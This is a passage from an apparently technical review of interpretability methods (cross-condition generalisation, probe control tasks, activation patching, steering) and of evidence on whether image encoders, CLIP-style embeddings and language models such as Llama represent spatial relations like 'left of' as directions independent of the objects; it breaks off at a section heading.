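Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned the idea of a held-out test into a general measure. They recorded neurons in monkeys that performed a task with eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each division they trained a linear classifier on some of the conditions in each group and tested it on the others. The average accuracy over all N choices of training conditions is the cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP):

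CCGP = (1/N) × sum over all choices of (accuracy on the conditions left out)

With three of the four conditions on each side used for training, N = 4 × 4 = 16.

For spatial relations, the conditions could be four pairs of objects, each in a "left" and a "right" version. There are then 16 ways to leave out one "left" and one "right" version for testing. In some of them, the classifier trains on "the cup is right of the table" and is tested on "the cup is left of the table". A strict test leaves out both versions of the same pair and uses pairs that have no objects in common.

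CCGP can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. In one part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained on all conditions could tell which of two contexts the animal was in about 90% of the time, but CCGP was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. In the network's last hidden layer, linear classifiers could almost perfectly separate the digits under all 35 divisions into two groups of four, but only the two divisions the network had learned to report had a CCGP above chance. A probe may therefore find "left" in a large activation just because almost any grouping can be separated there.

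Their second measure, the parallelism score, needs no classifier. Let f(left, i) be the average activation when pair i is in the "left" relation. For each pair, take the difference between the two relations and scale it to length 1:

d_i = [f(left, i) − f(right, i)] / ‖f(left, i) − f(right, i)‖

The score is the average of d_i·d_j over all combinations of two different pairs. Each of these products is the cosine of the angle between two directions: 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the earlier example of a relation direction, the cup and table had the sums (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −1), which differ by (0, 0, 2). The lamp and table also differ by (0, 0, 2), so the score is 1. Random conjunctive codes in a large space would score about 0. (Bernardi and colleagues didn't assume which conditions belonged together, so they tried all 24 pairings and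 took the highest score. With spatial scenes we can simply match the two versions that show the same objects.)

Parallel directions don't guarantee transfer. Suppose the component along the shared direction is +1 for "left" and −1 for "right" with a cup and table, but +6 and +4 with a lamp and sofa. The directions are parallel, yet a classifier with its threshold at 0 would label both lamp scenes "left". The parallelism score also doesn't measure how much activations vary within a condition.

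Location codes alone can give a parallelism score of 1 and perfect CCGP, so neither measure solves the (v, −v) problem. If a target in column 5 and a reference in column 2 swap places, the side-by-side activation changes by −3v in the target's half and +3v in the reference's half, whatever the objects are.

A CCGP well below 50% can mean that the code carries over with its direction reversed. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a person's own position on a screen was left or right, then applied it to two prey on the same screen. The CCGP was 73% for the prey the person had chosen and 32% for the other one, both far from the values for shuffled labels. The unchosen prey shared the same axis, but in the opposite direction. Something similar could happen with a probe trained on targets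 and applied to references, because when the target is on the left, the reference is on the right.

Kamath and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors in the same space, for parallelism. They took the vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the one for a mug under the table and added the one for a bowl under the table. If "on" minus "under" is the same for every object, the result should be closest to the vector for a bowl on the table. Across 7,200 such analogies with 25 objects, this worked only 9% of the time, which is below chance with four candidates, compared with 61% for an equivalent test of colours. This is probably because the calculation starts from the bowl under the table, and a small or misdirected change leaves the result near its starting point. Every scene used a table as the reference object, so even a high score would have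 shown only that the relation carries over between target objects, such as mugs and bowls.

### Checking what the probe contributes

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task that has little to do with how the network represents its input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The only way to succeed is to memorise a label for each word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

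selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task, but its selectivity was only 4.5 points because it could memorise enough to score 92.8% on the control.

A control task for spatial relations could give each combination of two objects and a relation a random label that stays fixed across scenes. This control is most informative when the data is split at random. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task can't exceed chance for words missing from training. The same limit applies to held-out objects, and testing on those objects already rules out memorisation of pairs.

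*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a problem with selectivity, the gap between a probe's score on the real task and its score on a control task with random labels. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one, although the researchers' other tests suggested that it added less of its own than the other probes did. The control task relies on the assumption that the random labels are unrelated to the activations, so that only the probe can have learned them. But the labels depend on the word, and the activations contain the word's identity. Barez and colleagues say that low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features, which is weaker than showing that it did.

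A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the sequence. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The spatial equivalent would shuffle "left" and "right" among scenes with the target in the same column. A probe of the target's activation that beats this control must be using something other than the target's location.

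### What activation patching shows

Probes can find information that the network doesn't use for its answer, as they did in the shape-counting network, so researchers also have to change the activations. In activation patching, they run the network on one scene and save an activation, then insert it at the same layer and position while the network processes a second scene with the opposite answer. If the answer changes to that of the first scene, something in the inserted activation affects the answer.

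In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song and colleagues measure the change with a margin:

M = logit(answer for the first scene) − logit(answer for the second scene)

A logit is the score a model gives a possible answer before it converts the scores to probabilities. The patch counts as a success if M becomes positive. The experiment includes only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer for both scenes, so the results show how the model succeeds, not why it sometimes fails.

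A failed patch is hard to interpret because the network may store the same information elsewhere, or other components may compensate for the change. A successful patch can also mislead, because it transfers the whole activation, including the objects' identities and perhaps the finished answer. For example, if both questions are "left or right?", a patch at the last token may just insert the word "left".

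Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, chose scenes that distinguish a patch carrying a position from one carrying a finished answer. They showed a vision-language model three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the one in a given position. In their example, the original answer is red. They then patched in the last token's activation from a run on differently coloured squares, where the right answer is the third square, which is black. If the patch carries the position, the model should output "blue", the colour of the third square in the original image. If it carries the finished answer, the model should output "black". In Qwen2-VL-7B, patches up to layer 19 did not change the answer, those at layers 20–22 produced the equivalent of "blue", and later ones produced the equivalent of "black".

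Yes-or-no questions would allow a similar test for relations across pairs. Suppose the first scene has a lamp left of a sofa and the question is "Is the lamp right of the sofa?", while the second has a cup right of a table and the question is "Is the cup left of the table?" Both answers are "no". If we patch from the first run to the second, a transferred answer would leave "no" in place, but a transferred "left" would change it to "yes". Because the scenes share no objects, a "yes" would be evidence that the relation code works across pairs.

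### Why location swap and role reversal test different things

A location swap exchanges the positions of the cup and the table but keeps the question "Is the cup left or right of the table?" A role reversal leaves the scene unchanged and asks "Is the table left or right of the cup?" instead. Both reverse the correct answer, but a network can pass one test and fail the other.

A network might always treat the smaller object as the target, whatever the question. Given a cup and a table, it answers questions about the cup's position correctly both before and after the two objects swap locations. When the roles are reversed, so that the question is about the table, it repeats its previous answer and is wrong. Another network might ignore the picture and always place cups to the left of tables. If the cup is on the left, this network handles the role reversal correctly, but it fails the location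 swap.

Ordinary accuracy can hide such failures. Song and colleagues found that the language backbones of some vision-language models scored 50% on synthetic scenes described in text by nearly always answering "left" or "above". These backbones got both questions right in 0% of both the swap and the reversal pairs.

The two changes also affect different activations. In the models studied, the scene comes before the question, and each token receives information only from earlier tokens. A role reversal therefore leaves every activation in the scene unchanged, so patching them has no effect, and any difference must arise at the question or later. A location swap does change the scene's activations, so patching them can change the answer. Researchers who only swap locations may find where the model represents the objects' places but miss how it marks which object is the target.

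### Steering, and what to compare it with

Steering adds a chosen vector instead of copying a whole activation:

h′ = h + α·d

Here d is the direction and α is the strength. If d was derived from examples with cups and tables and also changes the answer for lamps and sofas, the effect doesn't depend on the original pair of objects. But a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network, and when a question has only two possible answers, a network that changes its answer because of the disruption will often give the desired one. Researchers therefore compare the effect of d with the effects of random vectors of the same length.

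Outperforming random vectors is a fairly weak test. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/64, so the random vector has little overlap with whatever direction the network uses. A direction computed the same way from shuffled labels is a harder test because it comes from the same activations. Song and colleagues used random, shuffled and orthogonal controls when they steered the location codes at the object names in the question. All of these controls changed the model's answer much less often than the real directions did.

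A direction that passes these tests may still not represent a relation. Tehenan and colleagues steered a language model at its last token and counted a success when the relation word appeared in the output. A vector that only makes the word "left" more likely would pass that test. Yes-or-no questions would also help rule this out.

Steering can also mimic moving both objects together. Suppose the network compares two location codes. Adding k·v to the target pushes the answer towards "right", and adding it to the reference pushes the answer towards "left". Adding it to both should leave the answer unchanged, since the difference x_t − x_r stays the same. If the network instead stores the relation at the target's token, steering that token along the relation direction should change the answer, and adding the same vector to the reference shouldn't undo the change. Unlike the (v, −v) probe, this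 test depends on a comparison that the network itself makes.

### Learned directions that create their own effect

Instead of computing a direction from averages, researchers can search for one by gradient descent, adjusting it until patching along it changes the answer as intended. Patching along a direction d of length 1 replaces only that component:

patched activation = h_B + (d·h_A − d·h_B)·d

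Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use. In a simple example, each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the cup is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second would change the answer if it varied, but it is always 0. So h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), and the network uses neither number to tell left from right.

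Now suppose we patch along the diagonal, d = (1, 1)/√2. The component along d is 1/√2 for h_A and −1/√2 for h_B. Multiplying the difference, √2, by d gives (1, 1), so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The patch has used a difference in the first number, which is irrelevant, to set the second number to 1, a value it never takes in normal operation. This changes the answer, so d wrongly appears to represent "left".

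Testing on new objects wouldn't expose the false direction, because if the first number tracks "left" for every pair, the direction works for every pair too. Patching the whole activation is a better check. That gives (1, 0), and since the second number is still 0, the answer doesn't change. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole activation doesn't, the direction is suspect.

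Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this illusion in a language model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. One direction in an MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely to be true of every layer where the illusion appears. They also found a direction for the same information that passed further checks, and they argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than those inside an MLP.

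Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search for relation directions without choosing a relation in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A direction that was active whenever one object is left of another would be a candidate for a relation direction. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions, not reuse across objects, so it could just as well produce a direction for "mug left of table" or "left side of the picture". A candidate must still work for held-out object pairs, stay equally active when both objects move together, and change the network's answer when researchers alter it.

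## Do image encoders represent the relation apart from the objects?

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into activations, which other programs use to classify the picture, match it with text or answer questions about it. The input contains no word for "left of" that a probe could pick up, so any relation in the activations has to come from the picture. But many encoders end by averaging the activations from every part of the picture into one vector, which can lose information about which object is left of the other.

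### A test borrowed from infant research

Babies who have seen several pictures of a dot above a bar look longer at a dot below the bar than at a dot in a new place above it. Davidson, Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Spatial relation categorization in infants and deep neural networks*, gave a similar test to image encoders. Each trial has three images. For example, the first shows a target above a reference bar, the second shows the target somewhere else above the bar, and the third shows it below. The two new positions are equally far from the original one, so distance alone favours neither. The network passes the trial if its vector for the first image has a higher cosine similarity with the second than with the third. Guessing would pass half the trials. The test uses no probe, and the networks had no training on relations.

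Davidson and colleagues used 1,024 triplets per condition. They began with two convolutional networks, MobileNetV2 (2018) and ResNeXt (2017), which are older than the transformers most encoders now use. Some copies had random weights, some had been trained to classify ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, and some had been trained without labels on 221 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 30 months. They later added a vision transformer, which they trained with DINO, a method that rewards a network for producing similar vectors for altered copies of the same image.

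In half of the conditions the target was the same object in all three images. In the other half, the test images showed a different target from the first image. These are the shares of triplets that each network passed:

| Network and training | Above/below, same target | Above/below, different target | Between/outside, same target | Between/outside, different target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, random weights | 50% | 49% | 47% | 47% |
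| ResNeXt, random weights | 58% | 56% | 51% | 51% |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 88% | 80% | 68% | 61% |
| ResNeXt, ImageNet | 89% | 78% | 66% | 58% |
| MobileNetV2, child's video | 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| ResNeXt, child's video | 100% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Vision transformer, DINO on ImageNet | 92% | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| Vision transformer, DINO on child's video | 97% | 89% | 91% | 73% |

Changing the target lowered the scores of the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks by 7 to 11 points and made almost no difference to those trained on the child's video. If the vectors were purely conjunctive, every network would have fallen to about 50%, so something about "above" carries over to a new target. But the reference is the same bar throughout, so the test doesn't show whether anything carries over to a new pair of objects.

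The pattern held in computer-rendered 3D scenes with eight targets, including a rubber duck and a chess knight, although most of the trained networks did worse on them. The advantage of training on the child's video also shrank in these scenes, so this advantage may have depended partly on the simple drawings.

### How training removed left and right

When Davidson and colleagues turned the drawings by 90 degrees, so that "above" and "below" became "left" and "right", most of the trained networks fell to chance or below. A ResNeXt trained with DINO on the child's video still did well, and the researchers can't explain why. Babies three to four months old handle both versions.

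The researchers suspected that a routine training step made left/right harder to learn. Programmers often add mirror images of the training pictures, since a mirrored dog is still a dog. But the mirror image of a cup left of a table is a cup right of a table, so this teaches the network to give the two scenes similar vectors. To test this, the researchers trained three copies of ResNeXt on the child's video. The copy trained with left–right mirroring did well on above/below and badly on left/right. The copy trained with upside-down flips showed the opposite pattern. The copy trained without flips was only slightly worse at left/right than at above/below.

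This is good evidence about the cause because only the flips differed. An encoder may therefore fail on "left of" because of a choice its trainers made, so its failure is weak evidence about how hard the relation is to represent.

### Containment, where a probe succeeded and similarity failed

Another experiment compared an object inside a container with an object behind it. The first image showed the object inside, from a low camera angle that hid much of it. The two test images used a higher camera angle. One showed the object still inside but mostly visible, and the other showed it behind the container and partly hidden. On average, the trained networks judged the image with the object still inside as more similar to the first image only 39% of the time, which means they usually matched the images by how much of the object was visible.

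Yet a linear probe on the same vectors distinguished "inside", "behind" and "on top of" almost perfectly. The scenes combined 4 containers with 8 objects. Davidson and colleagues held out one container, one object and an eighth of the camera settings at a time, leaving 3 × 7 = 21 container-object pairs for training. On scenes where all three were new to the probe, the lowest accuracy for any pair was 92.7%, compared with 33% for guessing.

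A toy example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that a vector has two numbers. The first is 3 if the object is mostly hidden and −3 if it is mostly visible, and the second is 1 for "inside" and −1 for "behind":

first image (inside, hidden) = (3, 1)

inside, visible = (−3, 1)

behind, hidden = (3, −1)

The cosine between the first image and "inside, visible" is (−9 + 1)/10 = −0.8, while the cosine with "behind, hidden" is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Choosing the most similar image gives the wrong answer because visibility dominates the cosine. A probe can give visibility a weight of zero and use only the second number, which identifies the relation correctly every time.

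Averaging over the picture makes the problem worse. When the researchers compared activations from before the averaging step, the trained networks chose "inside" over "behind" 80% of the time instead of 39%.

The containment probe comes closest of these networks' results to showing a relation code that works across pairs, since both objects were new to it. But the probe could have relied on two shortcuts. In every "on top of" scene the container was upside down, so a probe could recognise those scenes from the container alone. "Inside" and "behind" also look different where the two objects meet, because the container's rim cuts across an object inside it and the back wall is visible behind that object. A detector for that local pattern would carry over to new objects without representing two objects and a relation between them. Nobody changed these activations to find out whether they affect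 anything.

### A relation direction for "same" and "different"

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) changed the activations in vision transformers that judge whether two objects are the same. Sameness isn't a spatial relation, and it is easier than "left of" in one important respect. It is symmetric, so the network doesn't have to mark which object is the target and which is the reference. But like "left of", it should apply to any pair of objects.

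Each image contained two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. They counted as the same only if both shape and colour matched. The researchers fine-tuned several pretrained encoders on 6,400 images to judge whether the two objects were the same. CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2 (a larger-scale successor to DINO) reached at least 97% accuracy on test images.

Both encoders work in two stages. In the perceptual stage, in the early layers, attention moves information mostly within each object, peaking at layer 3 in CLIP. Shape and colour occupy separate groups of directions here, and Lepori and colleagues could transplant an object's colour from another image without changing its shape, with the expected effect on the answer. In the relational stage that follows, attention is mostly between the two objects. This peaks around layer 6, and by then transplanting an object's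 colour or shape no longer has that effect.

To test how general the comparison in the relational stage is, the researchers took two objects that differed only in colour and overwrote the colour part of both objects' activations with the same made-up vector. A fully general comparison should then yield "same", whatever the vector is. This worked well when the vector was the sum of two real colour vectors, and less well when it was a blend of two. Vectors drawn at random from a distribution that resembled the real ones had limited success, and completely random vectors had none. The same held for shapes. So the network does more than memorise a list of objects, but its comparison works only for vectors fairly close to the real ones.

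A harder task gave more direct evidence that the network encodes the relation. The image contained two pairs of objects, and the network had to say whether both pairs showed the same relation (both "same" or both "different"), which requires working out each pair's relation and then comparing them. Linear probes could read each pair's relation from about layer 5 of CLIP onwards. When the researchers added the probe's "different" direction to a pair of matching objects at layer 5, the network treated the pair as different. Adding the direction that matched a pair's existing relation had little effect.

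This result fits a relation direction, a single vector that changes the relation for pairs of many shapes and colours. The probes stayed accurate in later layers, where adding the direction no longer worked, so here too the network needn't use a code that probes can read. The result held for CLIP and DINOv2 but not for the other encoders, and only after training on a task that can't be done without such a code.

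Transformers trained from scratch did much worse. On the simpler task, they got 76% of new combinations of shape and colour right. An extra training objective that kept shape and colour apart raised this to 86%, and one that pushed attention through the stages in order raised it to 92%. On the harder task, they stayed at chance unless they had both objectives, and even then they got only 77% of new combinations right.

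### SpaRRTa: newer encoders and two viewpoints

The evidence on spatial relations in newer encoders comes mostly from probes. In *SpaRRTa*, Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested 13 encoders on near-photographic scenes built with a game engine in five settings, such as a desert and a city. The encoders include CLIP, several versions of DINO up to DINOv3, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Another, VGGT, starts from the weights of DINOv2 and is trained further on 3D tasks such as estimating depth.

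Each scene contains a target, a reference and a human figure. The probe classifies the target as left of, right of, in front of or behind the reference. The correct answer depends on the camera's viewpoint in the egocentric version and on the human figure's in the allocentric version. The researchers discarded scenes in which the target was close to the border between two answers. Guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

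They used three probes. The simplest takes the average of all the patch activations and applies a linear classifier. The second learns how much weight to give each patch before averaging. The third learns four sets of weights at once, so it can pick out several objects separately. Averaged over the five settings, the first and third gave these accuracies:

| Encoder | Egocentric, plain average | Egocentric, four sets of weights | Allocentric, plain average | Allocentric, four sets of weights |
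|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41% | 63% | 37% | 53% |
| MAE | 60% | 93% | 43% | 71% |
| DINOv2 (large, with registers) | 70% | 95% | 52% | 75% |
| VGGT | 56% | 96% | 44% | 77% |

Extra capacity in the probe explains only part of the gap. The second probe has just 769 more parameters than the first (5,381 compared with 4,612), but it raised CLIP's egocentric accuracy from 41% to 59% and VGGT's from 56% to 88%. Kargin and colleagues conclude that spatial information is mainly in the patches and that averaging obscures it. The comparison of VGGT with DINOv2 supports this, because 3D training made the plain average less informative but slightly improved the most flexible probe's results on the patches.

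Location codes would produce the same pattern. A probe with four sets of weights can pick out the target with one set and the reference with another, and then do the subtraction itself. The allocentric version is harder for such a probe, because it also has to take into account where the human figure stands, and accuracy did fall for every encoder. For left and right from the camera's viewpoint, two horizontal positions are enough. (Front and back bring in height and depth, which are easy to confuse in a picture.)

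In the main experiment, the researchers did not hold out any objects. They trained a separate probe for each trio of target, reference and human figure, and tested it on new arrangements of the same trio. An encoder with an unrelated code for every trio could therefore do well. Such trio-specific codes would also explain how the plain average can stay above chance. If the patches have different features for "tree on the left" and "tree on the right", these differences remain after averaging, and a probe for that trio can learn them.

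In an additional experiment, a probe trained on a camel, a cactus and a human figure reached 82% on the egocentric version with DINOv2 after fine-tuning on 25 images of a camel, a barrel and a different human figure. A probe that started from random weights needed 500 images to do as well. This is evidence that the encoder's representations of the two trios partly overlap. It is weaker evidence than transfer without retraining would be, and the camel was in both trios.

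Kargin and colleagues also found that in the later layers of VGGT, patches of one object attend less to that object and more to the other objects than they do in DINOv2. A network would need to pass information between objects to compute their relations, but copying another object's location could produce the same attention pattern. Without an intervention, we can't tell which is happening.

### Can one vector per picture hold "left of"?

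CLIP and similar models encode a picture and a caption as one vector each and score how well they match by the cosine between the two vectors. These scores capture spatial relations poorly. *ReCLIP* (2022) found that the scores for computer-generated scenes depended little on whether the caption gave the right relation or its opposite.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that better training can't fully solve this, because no embedding of this kind could meet all the reasonable demands on it. (An embedding is the space of vectors that pictures and captions share.) The argument grants CLIP perfect encoders, which can place every picture and every caption wherever would be best. It then lists conditions for an ideal embedding. A picture's vector i has to match the vector t of its own description better than that of something else:

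i(x)·t(x) > i(x)·t(y)

Pictures with the same objects and attributes in different pairings, such as a red cup with a blue table and a blue cup with a red table, must not have parallel vectors. Pictures with the same objects in different spatial relations must not have identical vectors. If the conditions contradict each other even for perfect encoders and a few concepts, no real encoder can satisfy them for the many more concepts in the world.

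That last step seems right. But the contradiction can't come merely from using one vector and a dot product. Smolensky's tensor products, with their numbers written in a row, show why. Give each of three objects a place for the target role and a place for the reference role:

(cup-target, cup-reference, table-target, table-reference, lamp-target, lamp-reference)

A picture of a cup left of a table gets (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and a picture of a table left of a cup gets (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Let the full captions have the same vectors as their pictures, let "a cup" be (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and let "a lamp" be (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Every vector has length √2, so the first picture has these cosines:

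| Caption | Cosine with the picture of a cup left of a table |
|---|---|
| "the cup is left of the table" | 1 |
| "the table is left of the cup" | 0 |
| "a cup" | 0.5 |
| "a lamp" | 0 |

The two scenes have different vectors, and each picture matches its own description best. So for this small vocabulary, the first condition and the spatial one can both be met. Any proof of impossibility needs a further assumption, such as a stricter link between a scene's vector and the vectors for its objects. If a scene's vector had to be cup + table, the two scenes would have the same vector and the spatial condition would fail. How far the argument applies to real encoders depends on how closely their vectors follow such a link.

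An embedding that is not ideal can also still do far better than guessing. It could break one of the conditions for some rare combination of concepts and still match images to the right captions nearly every time. The argument also covers only the final vector, not what the patches contain.

Evidence from trained models, such as the lost left/right distinction in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, suggests that the picture's final vector loses a lot of information. The caption's vector loses information too. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how well a changed word can be recovered from CLIP's vector for a caption, compared with a plain list of the caption's words. CLIP kept 94% of the signal for colours but only 19% for spatial relations. With captions written by people, it kept 97% for colours and 31% for spatial relations. If the caption's vector barely encodes the relation,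 the score for matching caption to picture will be poor however good the picture's vector is.

### Direction that the matching score misses

In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the score is computed. They keep the encoder fixed and test whether a different calculation on its activations can distinguish "the cup is left of the table" from "the table is left of the cup".

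They begin with scores that compare individual words with individual patches. If such a score depends only on which words occur, the two captions tie, because they contain the same words. No amount of encoder training can change that. A more elaborate score also compares pairs of patches with pairs of words:

score = tr(πᵀAπB)

Here π gives how strongly each patch matches each word, and A contains a number for every pair of patches. The caption's target and reference enter the formula through B, which contains a number for every pair of words. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix.

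Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, in which the number from item 1 to item 2 equals the number from 2 to 1, and an antisymmetric part, in which the two numbers have opposite signs. The cross terms cancel, which leaves:

tr(πᵀAπB) = tr(πᵀA_sym π B_sym) + tr(πᵀA_anti π B_anti)

Reversing the relation in the caption changes only the sign of B_anti. If A contains distances between patches, it is symmetric, so A_anti is zero and the second term disappears. The score is then the same for both directions. For example, with the cup at x = 2 and the table at x = 5, the distance is 3 whichever object we start from, while the signed difference is −3 or +3 depending on the order.

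Li and colleagues therefore fill A with signed differences between patch positions. The score then reduces to a positive factor times

D = e·(c_target − c_reference)

where c is the average position of the patches that match a word, weighted by how well they match, and e is a direction in the picture that stands for the relation. Suppose there are two patches, at x = 0.2 and x = 0.7, and "cup" gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 while "table" gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Then:

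c_cup = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3

c_table = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6

For "left of", e is −1, so "the cup is left of the table" scores −(0.3 − 0.6) = 0.3 and the reversed caption scores −0.3. The method has no weights to train, so it cannot memorise training pairs.

The next table compares it with the normal matching score for CLIP and SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type. The first row uses 3,918 left/right items from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and VSR is another set of photographs with spatial captions:

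| Test set | Guessing | CLIP, normal score | CLIP, displacement | SigLIP2, normal score | SigLIP2, displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome, left/right | 50% | 49.6% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 92.1% |
| COCO-Spatial | 50% | 45.3% | 92.3% | 49.0% | 96.5% |
| What'sUp, subset A | 25% | 27.0% | 31.6% | 29.2% | 74.3% |
| What'sUp, subset B | 50% | 53.7% | 93.2% | 51.7% | 100% |
| VSR, horizontal | 50% | 53.9% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 76.1% |

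As a control, Li and colleagues paired each caption with an unrelated image from the same set. The displacement method's accuracy fell to about chance, so it doesn't succeed from the words alone. This control matters because a model can do well on some tests without the right image. On a different test, of who does what to whom, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 chose the right caption 93% of the time with the right image and 89% with an unrelated one.

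The main exception is subset A of What'sUp, where CLIP's patches often fail to show where each object is, so the method has no positions to compare. A variant that locates each word independently, which helps when objects differ in size, raised CLIP to 41%. Some of the remaining errors on VSR occur because the method always judges left and right from the viewer's perspective, while some captions use an object's own.

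The theorems don't explain CLIP's normal score, because they cover scores built from separate words. CLIP encodes the caption as a whole, so word order can affect the result. Reversing the caption changed its vector in all 3,918 Visual Genome items, and the two captions never tied, but CLIP scored the wrong one higher about half the time. Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether the picture's final vector has lost the direction or has kept it in a form that doesn't line up with the difference between the captions. *Is CLIP ideal?* could therefore be right about the final vector even if the patches still contain enough information to answer the question.

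The displacement method also doesn't show that the encoder's activations represent direction, because it takes each patch's position from the grid. The activations only have to show which patch looks like a cup and which looks like a table. An encoder with no location code in its activations could pass, as long as it kept the two objects' features in separate patches. SpaRRTa's probes get no grid coordinates, so they have to rely on information about positions or relations in the activations. This may partly explain why they reached only 63% with CLIP, although SpaRRTa's four-way questions are also harder.

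So the 90% is evidence that CLIP represents the objects separately. The comparison between them comes from the researchers' formula, which supplies the positions, assigns the plus and minus signs to target and reference, and subtracts. Vision-language models get location codes from encoders like these, but they aren't given this formula. Qwen3.6-27B, one such model, still chose the right caption for 89.7% of the Visual Genome items when Li and colleagues had it answer in words, so it must have its own way of comparing the two objects.

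## Do language models that read a description hold relations as directions?

A language model that reads "the cup is left of the table" gets the relation directly from the text, so it only has to store the relation, keep track of which object is on the left, and use both to answer questions. It might store the relation as a direction that works for any two nouns.

### Six relation vectors in Llama

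Tehenan and colleagues make the most direct claim that language models hold relations as directions. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes applied at the last token before the full stop identified the relation with 100% accuracy at layers 8, 16 and 24. The researchers then took each probe's weights as the model's vector for that relation and asked whether the vectors are arranged like the axes of a space.

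To test whether relations add up, the researchers added the average activation for "above" to the average for "right" and compared the sum with the average for "diagonally above and to the right". Over four such diagonals at layer 24, the mean cosine was 0.40, an angle of about 67°. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and kept only two dimensions. The mean cosine rose to 0.99 and the angle fell to 6°, and they base their case for a "spatial world model" on these two-dimensional results.

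A small example shows how a projection can do this. Suppose the sum is (1, 1, 0) and the composed relation is (1, 1, 3.2), so their cosine is 0.40. Projecting onto the first two coordinates turns both into (1, 1), which raises the cosine to 1. The original vectors still differ, but only in the third coordinate, which the projection removes.

The words "above" and "right" in the composed phrase could produce a fairly good fit by themselves. If each word leaves a trace at the last token, the composed vector will be positive on both axes and so fall in the correct quarter of the plane. A vector at a random angle within that quarter has an average cosine of 0.90 with the diagonal, so the 0.99 should be compared with 0.90, not 0. Projecting to two dimensions doesn't guarantee a good fit, since two random directions in a plane are 90° apart on average. With "in front" and "behind" included and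 three dimensions kept, the cosines ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, and the worst case was 34° off.

Another test was whether opposite relations have opposite vectors. These are the reported cosines:

| Model and layer | Pair | Full space | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 24 | left, right | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 24 | above, below | 0.447 | 0.978 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 24 | in front, behind | 0.113 | 0.995 |
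| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 20 | left, right | 0.168 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 20 | above, below | 0.205 | 1.000 |

Opposite vectors have a cosine of −1, but all of these cosines are positive. Tehenan and colleagues describe and draw the vectors as opposites but count higher values as better, so they probably reversed one vector in each pair before comparing them, though they don't say so. If they didn't reverse any, "left" and "right" point in almost the same direction and the claim fails.

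If the cosines were computed in the full activation space, then "left" and "right" are close to opposite in Llama, at about −0.96, which is a substantial result. "In front" and "behind" are almost at a right angle, at about −0.11, which is less opposed than unrelated relations would be. By the approximation that Tehenan and colleagues give, each probe vector points from the average of the other relations towards its own, and this alone produces a cosine of −0.2 between any two of six relations with nothing in common. In Qwen3-1.7B, the values for opposites (0.17 and 0.20) are hardly larger than those for pairs that should be at right angles (0.10 for above and left, 0.12 for below and right), yet the projection turns the opposites into near-perfect ones.

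They also report that three PCA directions explain nearly 100% of the variance in the probe vectors. PCA first subtracts the vectors' average, and any four vectors then fit exactly into three dimensions. So if this figure comes from four relations, as in their PCA for the smaller models, three directions would explain 100% of the variance whatever the vectors were.

### Held-out objects, and steering towards a word

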